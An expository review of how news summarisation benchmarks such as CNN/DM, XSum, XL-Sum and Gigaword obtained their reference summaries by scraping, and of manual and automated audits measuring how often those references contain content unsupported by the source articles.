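# Factual consistency of the reference summaries in news summarisation benchmarks

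## How news articles came to have reference summaries

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main points. A program can do this extractively, by copying passages, or abstractively, by putting the content into new words. Most large summarisation datasets come from news. They pair each article, called the *source document*, with a short human-written text, called the *reference summary* or *reference*, that researchers treat as the correct summary.

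Researchers created the reference summaries in CNN/DM and XSum, two of the most widely used datasets, by scraping highlights and opening sentences from news sites. Journalists had written those texts to introduce stories or draw readers in, not to summarise them, so a *scraped reference* can state things that its source document does not support.

### What a reference is for

Researchers use references in training, in prompts and in scoring.

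In training, a model reads the source document and tries to predict the reference one word at a time. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(w*ₜ)

where T is the number of words in the reference, w*ₜ is its t-th word and P is the probability that the model gave to that word. The loss falls whenever the model finds the reference's next word more likely. No term in the formula depends on whether the source document supports the word, and so, as Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out, this kind of training does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to the source document.

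Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of general text, can summarise without specific training in the task. The user writes an instruction in the prompt and often adds a few worked examples for the model to imitate. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested ten models this way in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, using as examples five articles from the dataset's training portion, each with its reference summary. They chose short articles, of 50 to 150 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because the models of the time could read only a limited amount of text at once. They had to pick the XSum articles by hand because random draws occasionally included articles that faulty preprocessing had made unreadable.

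For scoring, the reference is the answer key. Researchers run a system on articles that it did not see in training, the test set, and compute how closely its summaries resemble the references. The usual measure is ROUGE, which Lin (2004) presented at a workshop in Barcelona. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that the two texts share; a repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in both. Then:

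precision = shared words ÷ words in the system's summary

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) preferred F1 for two reasons. Recall alone favours long summaries, and cutting every summary at a fixed length makes results hard to compare because the sensible length varies between datasets.

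In an example from Lin's slides, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three of the reference's four words, so both get a ROUGE-1 of 0.75, although the second reverses who killed whom. Their ROUGE-2 scores are also equal, because each shares one of the reference's three word pairs. Only their ROUGE-L scores differ, at 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

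ROUGE is a reference-based metric that compares a system's summary with the reference and ignores the source document, so its scores depend heavily on the quality of the reference. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked five people to summarise each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, but three or more of the five people agreed on only 0.63 sentences per article. Agreement rose to 1.39 sentences when the summaries also had to answer three supplied questions. Competent people often choose different content, so a dataset with one reference per article records only one person's choice, even when that reference contains no mistakes.

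Some evaluations have since stopped using the scraped reference summaries. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) still uses reference-based metrics because they are inexpensive and reproducible, but it compares the small models' output with summaries written by large language models. The stated reason is that the poor quality of the original references weakens the match between scores and human preferences.

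### Why researchers turned to scraping

For the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations of summarisation systems, people wrote reference summaries of newswire articles specifically for the task, and each article received several. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, call having several references a major advantage, since Lin designed ROUGE for use with multiple references. But the 2003 set had only 624 document-summary pairs and the 2004 set had 500, far too few to train a neural network.

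Researchers therefore looked for text that already existed in bulk and resembled a summary. Some trained models to recreate an article's headline from its first sentence, using the nearly ten million newswire documents in the Gigaword corpus. The New York Times had an archive of several hundred thousand articles with abstracts by library scientists, which are closer to real summaries than headlines are. Grusky and colleagues collected 1.3 million descriptions that 38 publishers had placed in the code of their web pages for search engines and social media. CNN/DM and XSum also reuse existing text, and each contains hundreds of thousands of pairs of articles and summaries.

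### CNN/DM, a converted quiz

CNN/DM began as a test of reading comprehension. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made questions from the bullet points that CNN and the Daily Mail printed beside their articles. They hid one name in a bullet point, and a program had to fill it in from the article. For example, a program had to work out which producer would not press charges in a story about the BBC dropping the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson after he attacked a producer. The researchers replaced names with arbitrary markers so that programs could not answer from general knowledge. They made roughly a million questions from about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, the latest from April 2015.

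A year later Nallapati and colleagues altered the scripts that built the quiz. They put all the bullets back in their original order, treated each one as a sentence and used the result as the summary. (*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) credits this step to Cheng and Lapata, who also worked with the Daily Mail articles in 2016.) See and colleagues then used a version with the real names restored, which is the version most people know. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has 287,113 pairs for training, 13,368 for validation (checking a model during development) and 11,490 for testing, or 311,971 in total. Other versions differ by a few hundred. Articles average 781 tokens and reference summaries average 56.

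The conversion to a summarisation dataset seems to have removed a safeguard. Hermann and colleagues had discarded every question whose answer did not appear in the article. This check was crude, since it covered one name at a time, but it did link the bullets to the text. Nallapati and colleagues restored all the bullets, so a reference summary could include a bullet naming someone the article never mentions, even if the question made from it had been discarded.

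The bullets also read oddly as continuous prose because they were written to sit beside an article. In the sample record on Hugging Face, for example, the article reports that an American woman died aboard a cruise ship that docked at Rio de Janeiro. The reference mentions her diabetes and hypertension and the 86 passengers who had fallen ill earlier, but not her death. It is a bad summary even though the article supports every statement in it. Support from the source document is one of several qualities of a good summary, and the rest of this discussion covers only that one.

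### Leftovers from the web page

Scraping also brings in text that belongs to the web page and not to the story. Kryściński and colleagues searched the references of two scraped datasets for recognisable patterns of such text and found links to other articles, placeholder text, raw HTML and uninformative passages. One CNN/DM reference contains an argument that the footballer Michael Carrick deserves a place in the England team, then ends with a "READ:" link to a story about a Christmas party. One Newsroom reference is just an invitation to visit the Washington Post's website.

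| Share of flawed references | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 0.47% | 5.92% | 4.19% |
| Newsroom | 3.21% | 3.22% | 3.17% |

In CNN/DM, the flaws are about ten times as common in the validation and test sets as in the training set. They affect 4.19% of the test set, or about 480 articles. A likely reason is that the sets cover different dates. Hermann and colleagues took all the validation articles from March 2015 and all the test articles from April 2015, while the training articles go back years, so a late change in how the sites wrote their highlights would affect the validation and test sets most.

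These percentages are approximate because they come from simple search patterns, which find only flaws with a recognisable form. The search would miss a well-formed English sentence that states something the article does not.

### XSum and the missing first sentence

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built XSum, introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, because copying worked too well on the older datasets. A program that returned the first four sentences of a Daily Mail article scored 40.68 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, and abstractive systems struggled to beat it. Narayan and colleagues wanted a task that called for new wording, in which a system writes one sentence saying what the article is about.

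Articles on the BBC's website often open with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author. The page's code gives that sentence its own label, so a script can find it. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 archived articles from 2010 to 2017 and used a script to extract the introductory sentence from each one as the reference summary. The rest of the article became the source document. They then randomly divided the pairs into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing. The source documents average 431 words and the references 23.

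Copying failed on this material. The first remaining sentence scored only 16.30 on ROUGE-1, and even the best single sentence in each article, which the researchers chose using the reference, reached just 29.79. About 36% of the words in XSum references do not occur in the source document, compared with 17% for CNN and for the Daily Mail. Narayan and colleagues took these figures as evidence that the references are more abstractive. That is partly right, but counting new words does not show whether the journalist rephrased something or stated a fact that the rest of the article does not repeat.

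News stories follow the inverted pyramid, with the most newsworthy facts at the top and the details below. When Kryściński and colleagues had people mark the important sentences in 100 CNN/DM articles, nearly 60% of the marks fell in the first third. Journalists who open with who did what, and where, don't need to repeat it. CNN/DM keeps the opening in the source document and takes its references from the bullets, but XSum removes the opening sentence to use as the reference, so the remaining text may lack those facts.

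The following example is invented, but the cut is exactly the one that XSum makes.

For example, a source document might read "It happened on Mill Road in the town on Sunday. Two men were taken to hospital." and have the reference summary "Two men have been attacked in Ashford by a gang armed with bats." The source doesn't name the town or mention an attack, a gang or bats.

These three sentences were consecutive and made sense until the cut, which left "it" and "the town" with nothing to refer to. No person or machine could work out from the source document that the town is Ashford or that there was a gang.

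The source documents in real pairs lack context to different degrees. In the sample that Narayan and colleagues print, the document opens by saying where "the incident" took place without explaining what it was, but later paragraphs supply the emergency landing and the two deaths that the reference reports. Guo and colleagues print a pair whose document is missing more. The reference says that Katie Archibald won omnium gold at the European track championships in Paris. The document begins with "Archibald, 22, dominated the event" and never gives her first name or mentions the omnium, the championships or Paris.

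Maynez and colleagues, whose annotators went through 500 XSum references word by word, found unsupported words in 76.9% of them.

### Consistent, true, or neither

The Mill Road pair is enough to fix the terms on which the evidence depends.

*Factual consistency*, which many papers call faithfulness, is the property that everything in a summary can be inferred from its source document. The wording does not have to match, and plain inference is allowed. In the Archibald pair, for example, the reference calls her a British Olympic champion, which follows from the source document's statement that the Scottish cyclist won gold in Rio. The Mill Road reference is not factually consistent. A reader can infer from its source document that two men came to harm or fell ill, but not the cause, which could have been a car crash.

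*Factuality* is truth about the world, whether or not the source document supports the statement. If the reporter got the story right, the Mill Road reference is entirely factual but inconsistent with its source document. Conversely, if the attack took place on Saturday and the reporter wrote "Sunday" by mistake, a summary that says "Sunday" is consistent with the source but false.

*Extrinsic content* is content that the source document neither states nor implies. In the reference, the attack, Ashford, the gang and the bats are all extrinsic. An *intrinsic error* misrepresents material from the source document. "Two men were taken to a hospital on Mill Road" would be an intrinsic error, because the source document mentions the men, the hospital and the road but does not connect them in this way.

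*Factuality models* are programs that estimate how well a source document supports a summary. Despite their name, they measure consistency with the source rather than truth. They are *reference-free metrics* because they need only the summary and the source document, so researchers can also use them to evaluate the reference summaries.

Researchers disagree about whether extrinsic content is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept it where it is true and improves the summary, on the grounds that human writers naturally draw on what they know. Guo and colleagues hold that the only certain requirement of a summary is that its content comes from the source. Including "Ashford" plainly helps a reader of the BBC's page, but a system that has only the source document must guess such details. Maynez and colleagues give an example from an article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor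 of London. The reference gives the year of the election as 2016, which the article never mentions. A model that had learned from a large body of other text also correctly supplied 2016, but in the same sentence it invented a Conservative MP named "Zac Goldwin".

### XL-Sum and the bold paragraph

In *XL-Sum*, Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to the BBC's services in other languages and collected 1,005,292 pairs in 44 languages, including 301,444 in English. For the summary, they used the bold paragraph of one or two sentences that typically opens a BBC story. They chose this over XSum's rule because they found that the first line of many articles held the author's name or the date of the last change.

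The XL-Sum script accepts a paragraph as a reference if it is one of the first two in the article and at least 95% of its text is bold or linked. The rest of the article, including image captions but not the headline, becomes the source document, which must be at least twice as long as the reference.

These rules deal well with stray names and dates, but they concern only position, formatting and length, and none compares the content of the two texts. The script also still removes the opening from the story, and the headline is gone too, so a fact that appeared only in those two places is missing from the source document. Hasan and colleagues hired annotators to check samples in ten of the languages, and in all ten the annotators found references with information that the article did not support. Much of it was minor, such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. One reference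 included "President-elect Joe Biden", but the article never used the name Joe.

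## Word-by-word annotation of XSum references

Maynez and colleagues mainly wanted to know how often summarisation systems wrote things that their source documents did not support. They arrived at the 76.9% figure by putting the XSum references through the same procedure as the systems' summaries. The figure depends on what the annotators marked and how many of them had to agree.

### What the annotators did

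The researchers drew 500 articles at random from XSum's 11,334 test articles, since annotating the whole test set would have cost too much. For each article they took the reference and the one-sentence summaries of four systems, all of which had learned from XSum's training pairs:

- PTGen, the model that See and colleagues published in 2017, can copy words directly from the source document as well as choosing them from its own vocabulary.
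- TConvS2S, which Narayan and colleagues introduced alongside XSum, is a convolutional network that also takes the article's topics into account.
- TranS2S is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and started its training on XSum from random values.
- BertS2S has the same design but started from BERT, an already trained language model.

The researchers also trained a GPT model on XSum, but they left it out of the annotation because its ROUGE scores were poor.

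The annotators were fluent English speakers who trained in two pilot rounds, on documents that the researchers did not use again. They saw one article and one summary at a time, and had strict instructions to judge only whether the article supported the summary, not how good it was. They highlighted each unsupported span of words and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to leave paraphrases and plain inferences unmarked. Three annotators judged each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, for 7,500 judgements in total.

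Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations* describes the released data, which give the start and end of each span. A span can be as short as a word or as long as the summary. In the card's sample record, an annotator labelled a whole sentence by BertS2S, about the golfer Rory McIlroy leading a tournament, as extrinsic.

### The results

| Summaries | Extrinsic content | Intrinsic errors | Either | Fleiss' kappa |
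|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% | 0.71 |
| PTGen | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% | 0.70 |
| TConvS2S | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% | 0.73 |
| TranS2S | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% | 0.67 |
| BertS2S | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% | 0.67 |

About 385 of the 500 references (76.9%) contained something that the source document did not support. Nearly all of these had extrinsic content, which appeared in 73.1% of all references, while intrinsic errors appeared in 7.4%. The last two figures add up to 3.6 points more than 76.9%, so at least 3.6% of references had both kinds, and at most 3.8% had only an intrinsic error.

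With 500 randomly chosen articles, the sampling error on the 76.9% is a little under four percentage points either way. Narayan and colleagues divided XSum's pairs at random, so the estimate should also hold for the training references. It does not carry over to other datasets, because Maynez and colleagues trace the references' extrinsic content to XSum's use of introductory sentences, and CNN/DM takes its references from a different source. They also argue that systems that add unsupported content to single-sentence summaries will do so in datasets with longer summaries, which is plausible but concerns systems rather than references.

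Fleiss' kappa measures how far several annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the annotators had assigned the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers calculated kappa word by word, with each word labelled as supported, intrinsic or extrinsic. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.61 and 0.80 are substantial agreement. The 0.71 for references is in the middle of that range, and the annotators found the references about as easy to judge as the systems' summaries.

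The researchers compared the summaries using an analysis of variance followed by Tukey's test, which corrects for multiple comparisons, with a threshold of p < 0.01. The references had significantly fewer intrinsic errors than all four systems. They also had significantly more extrinsic content than PTGen and BertS2S, and TConvS2S had significantly more than PTGen. The paper reports no other significant differences in extrinsic content, and no tests for the column that combines both kinds, so the references' position in the middle of that column does not justify ranking them against the systems.

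The journalists' sentences thus contained more material from outside the source document than those of any system, though the difference from TConvS2S and TranS2S was not significant. This makes sense, because the journalists knew the whole story and the systems saw only the part that XSum kept as the source document. The systems more often misrepresented what the document did contain. PTGen, which can copy words from the document, had the least extrinsic content and the most intrinsic errors. Copying kept its wording close to the document but did not stop it from combining those words into claims that were not there.

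The 2020 systems' scores are now out of date. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper on steering a model away from unsupported words while it writes, had a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters summarise 2,500 XSum test articles, given an instruction but no example references. A factuality model judged that the source documents supported 81.5% of its sentences, or 87.0% with the steering. In 2020, only 20.7% to 26.9% of each system's summaries had no words that all three annotators marked as unsupported. The size of the gap is uncertain because a program scoring sentences is not the same test as three people marking words, but its direction is hardly in doubt.

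In a separate exercise, annotators saw only the summaries, without the articles, and marked anything repetitive or incoherent. By the same counting rule, they found repetition in none of the references and incoherence in 0.8%. Among the system summaries, repetition ranged from 8.7% to 17.5% and incoherence from 9.5% to 20.3%. The XSum references read well, so a reader has to check the source documents to notice that anything is wrong.

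### One word, three annotators

A summary counts as having extrinsic content if all three annotators marked at least one word of it as extrinsic, and the same rule applies to intrinsic errors. One unsupported year is enough if all three mark it. But if one annotator marks a town, another marks a weapon and the third marks nothing, Maynez and colleagues list the summary as faithful. The 23.1% of references that they call faithful are those left after this count, so some of them probably have marks from one or two annotators.

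The unanimity rule matters most for intrinsic errors. The annotators marked 276 intrinsic spans in the references, but only 37 references (7.4% of 500) met the rule. If each of the three annotators marked one span in each of those 37, that accounts for 111 spans. Unless those references had several intrinsic spans each, the annotators did not all agree on most of the other 165.

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 11 datasets for testing factuality models, uses the same judgements but labels each of the 2,500 summaries by majority vote. This classes only 10.2% as consistent, compared with an average of 23.4% across the five groups when a summary counts as inconsistent only if all three annotators marked it. *TRUE* gives no separate figure for references, but a majority vote would class at least 76.9% of them as inconsistent, because all three annotators marked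 that many.

Some of the labels from this vote are wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four large language models to relabel 160 of these summaries. The models' combined label differed from the original in 39.4% of cases. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed summaries without seeing either label, and concluded that the original label was wrong for 16.9% of the sample. They estimate that at least 11.6% of the labels in the whole set are wrong.

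Only about 10.6% of the labels were "consistent". Even if all of those were wrong, the vote must have wrongly classed at least another 6% of the sample as inconsistent. A majority vote therefore identifies more of the inconsistent summaries than the unanimity rule, but also mislabels more of the consistent ones. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so they would have missed any mistake that the annotators and the models shared. Their sample also mixes references with systems' summaries, so it cannot be used to correct the 76.9%.

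### How much of a reference the annotators marked

Because one word is enough, the 76.9% could in principle consist of sentences with a single stray detail. The span counts that Maynez and colleagues give in an appendix rule that out. The three annotators marked 1,807 extrinsic spans in the 500 references, and the average span was 7.11 words long:

1,807 spans × 7.11 words ≈ 12,850 words

12,850 words ÷ (500 references × 3 annotators) ≈ 8.6 words per reference

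XSum references average 23 words, of which an annotator marked about 37% as extrinsic. This percentage includes references in which an annotator marked nothing, so the share is higher in the rest.

This is an estimate because 7.11 words is the average length across both extrinsic and intrinsic spans. The researchers do the same multiplication for two systems and get 12,075 extrinsic words for PTGen and 9,302 for BertS2S, both fewer than in the references. The 276 intrinsic spans would add about 1.3 words per reference.

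The appendix also gives an average of 3.61 extrinsic spans per reference, which is the total across all three annotators. Each annotator marked about 1.2 spans per reference on average, so the typical case is a single phrase of around seven words. The phrase includes words such as "in" and "the", which assert nothing by themselves, so 37% is the share of the text that annotators marked, not the share of facts that lack support.

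### From one word to most of the sentence

The Zac Goldsmith reference is a very mild case, with one unsupported word, "2016", out of 16. The source article supports its main claim, that he will stand for the Conservatives, by calling him the favourite for the Tory nomination and reporting that he won 70% of the 9,227 votes in an online primary. The article also mentions that Boris Johnson, the mayor at the time, would step down "next year", but a reader can't infer 2016 from that without knowing when the article appeared. If all three annotators mark the year, the reference counts towards the 76.9% because of that word alone.

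Maynez and colleagues also show system summaries of the same article, which vary widely in accuracy. The document fully supports BertS2S's summary, which says that Goldsmith had been chosen to contest the election. TranS2S's summary describes Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London and the chosen candidate, although the document mentions him only as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival. PTGen's summary says that a UKIP leader named Nigel Goldsmith had been elected mayor. In the percentages, the reference with its extra year counts the same as PTGen's false summary.

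At the other end, an XSum pair in the appendix to *PrefixNLI* closely resembles the invented Mill Road example. The source document says that "it" happened on the Linn Road in the town on a Sunday afternoon, that two men went to hospital and that the police want information about the attack. The reference says that a gang with baseball bats and a hatchet assaulted two men in Larne, County Antrim. The document supports the assault, since it mentions an attack. Harary and colleagues point out that it does not support the town or the weapons, and it does not mention a gang either. These unsupported details, with the small words that attach them to the sentence, make up 14 of the reference's 19 words.

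The same appendix prints two XSum articles with summaries written by a language model. The summary of a rowing article makes a clear intrinsic error, which is also false, by putting the British eight second behind the Netherlands. According to the article, Romania won and the British held off the Dutch.

The other is harder to judge. The article says that a footballer named Pidgeley had been playing for Leatherhead, that Forest Green are second in their league, and that Pidgeley could make his "Rovers debut" when they host Aldershot. The model wrote that he currently plays for Forest Green, which Harary and colleagues count as unsupported. But the club's full name is Forest Green Rovers, and a reader who knows this would draw the same conclusion. The opening sentence that XSum removed presumably announced the signing. Annotators must often decide whether a detail is a fair inference or an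 addition, which may explain some of the gap between a kappa of 0.71 and perfect agreement.

### Unsupported does not mean false

Harary and colleagues sum up the 2020 result as showing that over 70% of XSum's references contain factual inconsistencies. This is correct in the technical sense, but readers could easily take it to mean that most of these BBC sentences are wrong. The Larne reference, like the Mill Road one, can be entirely true and still count as inconsistent.

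The introduction to the paper by Maynez and colleagues says that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations, the researchers' term for extrinsic content, were erroneous, but this finding covers only the system summaries. The researchers presumed the references to be factual and did not check them for truth, so the 90% should not be applied to the 73.1% of references with extrinsic content. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) supports the presumption in general terms, reporting that inconsistent references usually contain true information that the document lacks.

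Even the 7.4% of references with intrinsic errors may still be true. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States but never connects the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" in the summary makes an intrinsic error, although the phrase is factually correct.

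## Small manual audits of XSum, CNN/DM and Gigaword

Maynez and colleagues applied their word-by-word method only to XSum. For CNN/DM and Gigaword, the evidence comes mostly from audits in which researchers read between 100 and 1,000 references and gave each one a single verdict. Two of these audits also cover XSum, with figures of 55% and about 90%, compared with 76.9% from the word-by-word count.

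### Six classes, one label

*How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (Tejaswin, Naik and Liu, 2021) examined 200 document-summary pairs from each of XSum, CNN/DM and Gigaword. In Gigaword, where the task is to recreate a headline from an article's first sentence, the source documents average about 30 words and the references about eight.

The researchers gave each pair the first of these six labels that fitted it:

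1. Incomplete or irrelevant: the reference ends abruptly or has nothing to do with the source document.
2. Entity missing: the reference contains a name, date, event or other entity that the source document lacks.
3. Evidence missing: the reference is complete and the source document contains all its entities, but it relies on concepts that the source document lacks.
4. Extractive: the reference copies words from the source document, mostly in the same order, with minor changes.
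5. Paraphrase: most of the words are new or in a different order, but the writer did not have to reason from the source document.
6. Inference: the writer had to draw a conclusion, or work out who or what a phrase in the source document meant.

The first three classes are kinds of noise, and the other three are degrees of difficulty. A reference belongs in one of the difficulty classes only if the source document contains its complete context.

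Two of the researchers labelled the pairs independently. They chose the same class for 70% of the Gigaword pairs, 68% of the CNN/DM pairs and 73% of the XSum pairs, and the whole team discussed the rest until they agreed. The percentages may look low because many of the disagreements were between two kinds of noise or two degrees of difficulty, but the paper does not report how often the two researchers disagreed about whether a reference was noisy at all.

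| Class | Gigaword | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three noise classes | 44.5% | 18% | 55% |
| Extractive | 24.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrase or inference | 31% | 64% | 45% |

Almost 14% of the Gigaword references were incomplete or irrelevant, compared with two of the 200 in XSum and none in CNN/DM. One Gigaword sentence reports that the United States beat Uruguay at the Rugby World Cup, but its headline is "London testing, please ignore." Another headline ends with "by Carole Landry", which looks like a reporter's byline and does not appear in the source sentence.

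Because each reference gets only one label, a reference that lacks support for both a name and a concept counts only as "entity missing", and a noisy reference gets no difficulty label. Tejaswin and colleagues say that most of the XSum references in the "entity missing" class could also have been labelled paraphrase or inference, and that in hindsight they could have used two labels, one for quality and one for complexity. This does not affect the noise totals, because the noise classes come first in the labelling order.

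The totals have two other weaknesses. They treat a reference with one unsupported name the same as one with several unsupported facts, and there is no class for intrinsic errors. The missing class can make little difference for XSum, where the counts by Maynez and colleagues imply that at most 3.8% of references had only an intrinsic error. There is no such limit for CNN/DM and Gigaword.

### Gigaword with the rest of the article put back

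*Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) reports a larger audit of Gigaword. Three people judged 1,000 random pairs from the test set, deciding whether the source sentence entailed the headline, meaning that a reader could infer the headline from it. They accepted a rounded number, such as "70,000 employees" for 69,700 people. They rejected "Three foreign boxers join British stable" because the sentence said that a British promoter had signed three title contenders but not that they were foreign.

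At least two of the three judges accepted 70.3% of the headlines as supported by the article's first sentence. When the judges had the full article, the share rose to 92.8%. The unsupported share therefore fell from 29.7% to 7.2%, so about three-quarters of the mismatch came from keeping only the first sentence, which contains on average 6.6% of the article's words. Similarly, in a Japanese dataset, judges accepted 61.4% of headlines when they had the first three sentences of the article and 94.2% when they had all of it.

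The headline writers had mostly kept to their articles, but the dataset's builders then removed the text that supported the headlines. XSum has a similar problem because its builders removed each article's opening sentence. The same test would not work on XSum, because the removed sentence is the reference itself, and restoring it would make every reference fully supported.

The 29.7% is well below the 44.5% that Tejaswin and colleagues found for the same dataset. Part of the gap probably comes from their "incomplete or irrelevant" class, since the source sentence often still supports a headline that breaks off early. Without that class, their figure drops to about 31%. Its closeness to 29.7% is partly luck, because a headline unrelated to its sentence fails both tests.

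### Editing references until they are consistent

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* introduces the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB), which tests whether a language model prefers a consistent summary of an article to an inconsistent one. Because the consistent summaries had to be reliable, Tam and colleagues checked 500 references from XSum and 100 from CNN/DM and corrected the inconsistent ones.

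Annotators could use common sense but no other outside knowledge, such as the capital of a country or the rules of a sport. One article reports a woman's fall from Peveril Point. A summary that said she fell from "a cliff" would fail, even if Peveril Point is a cliff, because readers couldn't learn that from the article.

Four of the researchers annotated the summaries. Two of them judged each summary and resolved any disagreement by discussion. They then corrected each inconsistent reference with the smallest edit that would make it consistent, usually removing or changing a few words, and two annotators checked the result. They edited roughly 90% of the XSum references and 30% of the CNN/DM references.

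Some edits changed only a phrase. In one XSum reference, a British man goes missing in Vietnam while trying to climb "the country's highest mountain". The article names the mountain and gives its height but does not say it is the highest, so the annotators changed the phrase to "a mountain". Other edits removed most of the story. One reference reported that a five-year-old girl had been found with her dead father in a crashed car that had been in a ditch "for some time". The edited version is "A girl has been found in a crashed car."

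The two annotators agreed on 91.3% of summaries before discussion, which is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. That figure covers the references and the summaries that seven models wrote of the same 500 XSum articles, of which the annotators found 3,124 out of about 3,500 inconsistent. Nearly nine in ten of everything they read was therefore inconsistent, and two people who each answered "inconsistent" nine times out of ten at random would agree on 82% of the summaries (0.9² + 0.1²).

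The choice of articles may also have raised the XSum figure. Tam and colleagues limited the articles they sampled to 512 tokens because they used the same limit for the models. An XSum article of average length would usually exceed that, so the sample probably favoured short articles, which have less room to repeat the facts from the missing first sentence.

### Other counts for CNN/DM

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization*, wanted a better way to score systems that copy sentences. Three graduate students read 150 CNN/DM test articles and, for each sentence of the reference, looked for the sentences in the article that fully covered its content. The researchers then sorted the references into three groups:

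- In 89 references (59.3%), the annotators could match the sentences to the article.
- In 41 (27.3%), they found at least one "noisy" sentence.
- In the other 20 (13.3%), they found sentences that they could not match to particular sentences in the article.

The noisy group mixes different faults, so the 27.3% is not a rate of inconsistency. One noisy sentence, "Click here for all the latest Floyd Mayweather vs Manny Pacquiao news", is not in the article. Another says that the film *Furious 7* opens on Friday, which the annotators considered an unimportant detail. The last group is also mixed, since it includes references that summarise a whole article in very general terms.

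Any reference with an unsupported sentence should be in one of the last two groups, so these counts suggest that at most 61 of the 150 references (40.7%) had one. The sample was not fully random, however, because it included the first 50 articles in the test set and 20 from an earlier study.

A much newer check, *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), suggests a lower limit. It examined HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise invented content. The benchmark pairs 10,000 CNN/DM references, which its builders assumed to be faithful, with false summaries written by ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues split the summaries into sentences and had five open-weight language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether the article supported each one.

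All five models rejected at least one sentence in 1,444 of the 10,000 references (14%). A human annotator then checked 27 of the rejected sentences, from 25 references, and found 24 unsupported, one supported and two unclear. If the same share of the other rejected sentences is unsupported, about 13% of the references contain a sentence that the article does not support.

The true share is probably higher, because a sentence counted only if all five models rejected it, and the models miss subtle errors. The same researchers looked at 25 system-written summaries of CNN/DM articles. A person reading sentence by sentence found that 28% of them mixed supported and unsupported sentences, while the models on average found such a mixture in 14% of the full set of 1,017.

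Some of the errors that the annotator confirmed are also debatable. One reference attributes an argument to "CNN's Carol Costello", and the annotator marked it as wrong because the article is a first-person opinion piece by Costello. Many readers would accept this attribution as fair. Another reference is more clearly wrong, because it attributes to the commentator Danny Cevallos a rhetorical question that his article does not contain.

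In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) analysed 100 questions from the CNN part of the reading-comprehension dataset that later became CNN/DM, and judged 25 of them practically unanswerable. The questions were based on the same bullet points, but the 25% figure is not a rate of unsupported bullets.

In eight of the 25, the software that replaced names with markers made a mistake. In one, it gave two different markers to the same organisation, so a reader could not match the bullet to the article. The summarisation version, which keeps the real names, does not have this problem. Chen and colleagues found the other 17 too ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer with confidence. Some of those bullets may lack support, but others may be hard only because the markers hide names that a reader would recognise. The study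 also judged one bullet at a time, while a CNN/DM reference contains several.

### How far the rates agree

Each audit covers only a sample, so chance affects its result. For a share p among n randomly chosen references, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Tejaswin and colleagues called 18% of 200 CNN/DM references noisy, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200), or about 5 percentage points either way. The table applies the same formula to every audit, although Mao and colleagues and Tam and colleagues did not use simple random samples.

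| Dataset | Audit | References | What counted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Tejaswin and colleagues | 200 | Missing entity or concept, or incomplete | 55% | 48–62% |
| XSum | Maynez and colleagues | 500 | At least one word marked by all three annotators | 76.9% | 73–81% |
| XSum | Tam and colleagues | 500 | Any edit needed | about 90% | 87–93% |
| CNN/DM | Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | A sentence rejected by all five models | 14.4% | 14–15% |
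| CNN/DM | Tejaswin and colleagues | 200 | Missing entity or concept | 18% | 13–23% |
| CNN/DM | Mao and colleagues | 150 | A noisy sentence, including trivial details | 27.3% | 20–34% |
| CNN/DM | Tam and colleagues | 100 | Any edit needed | about 30% | 21–39% |
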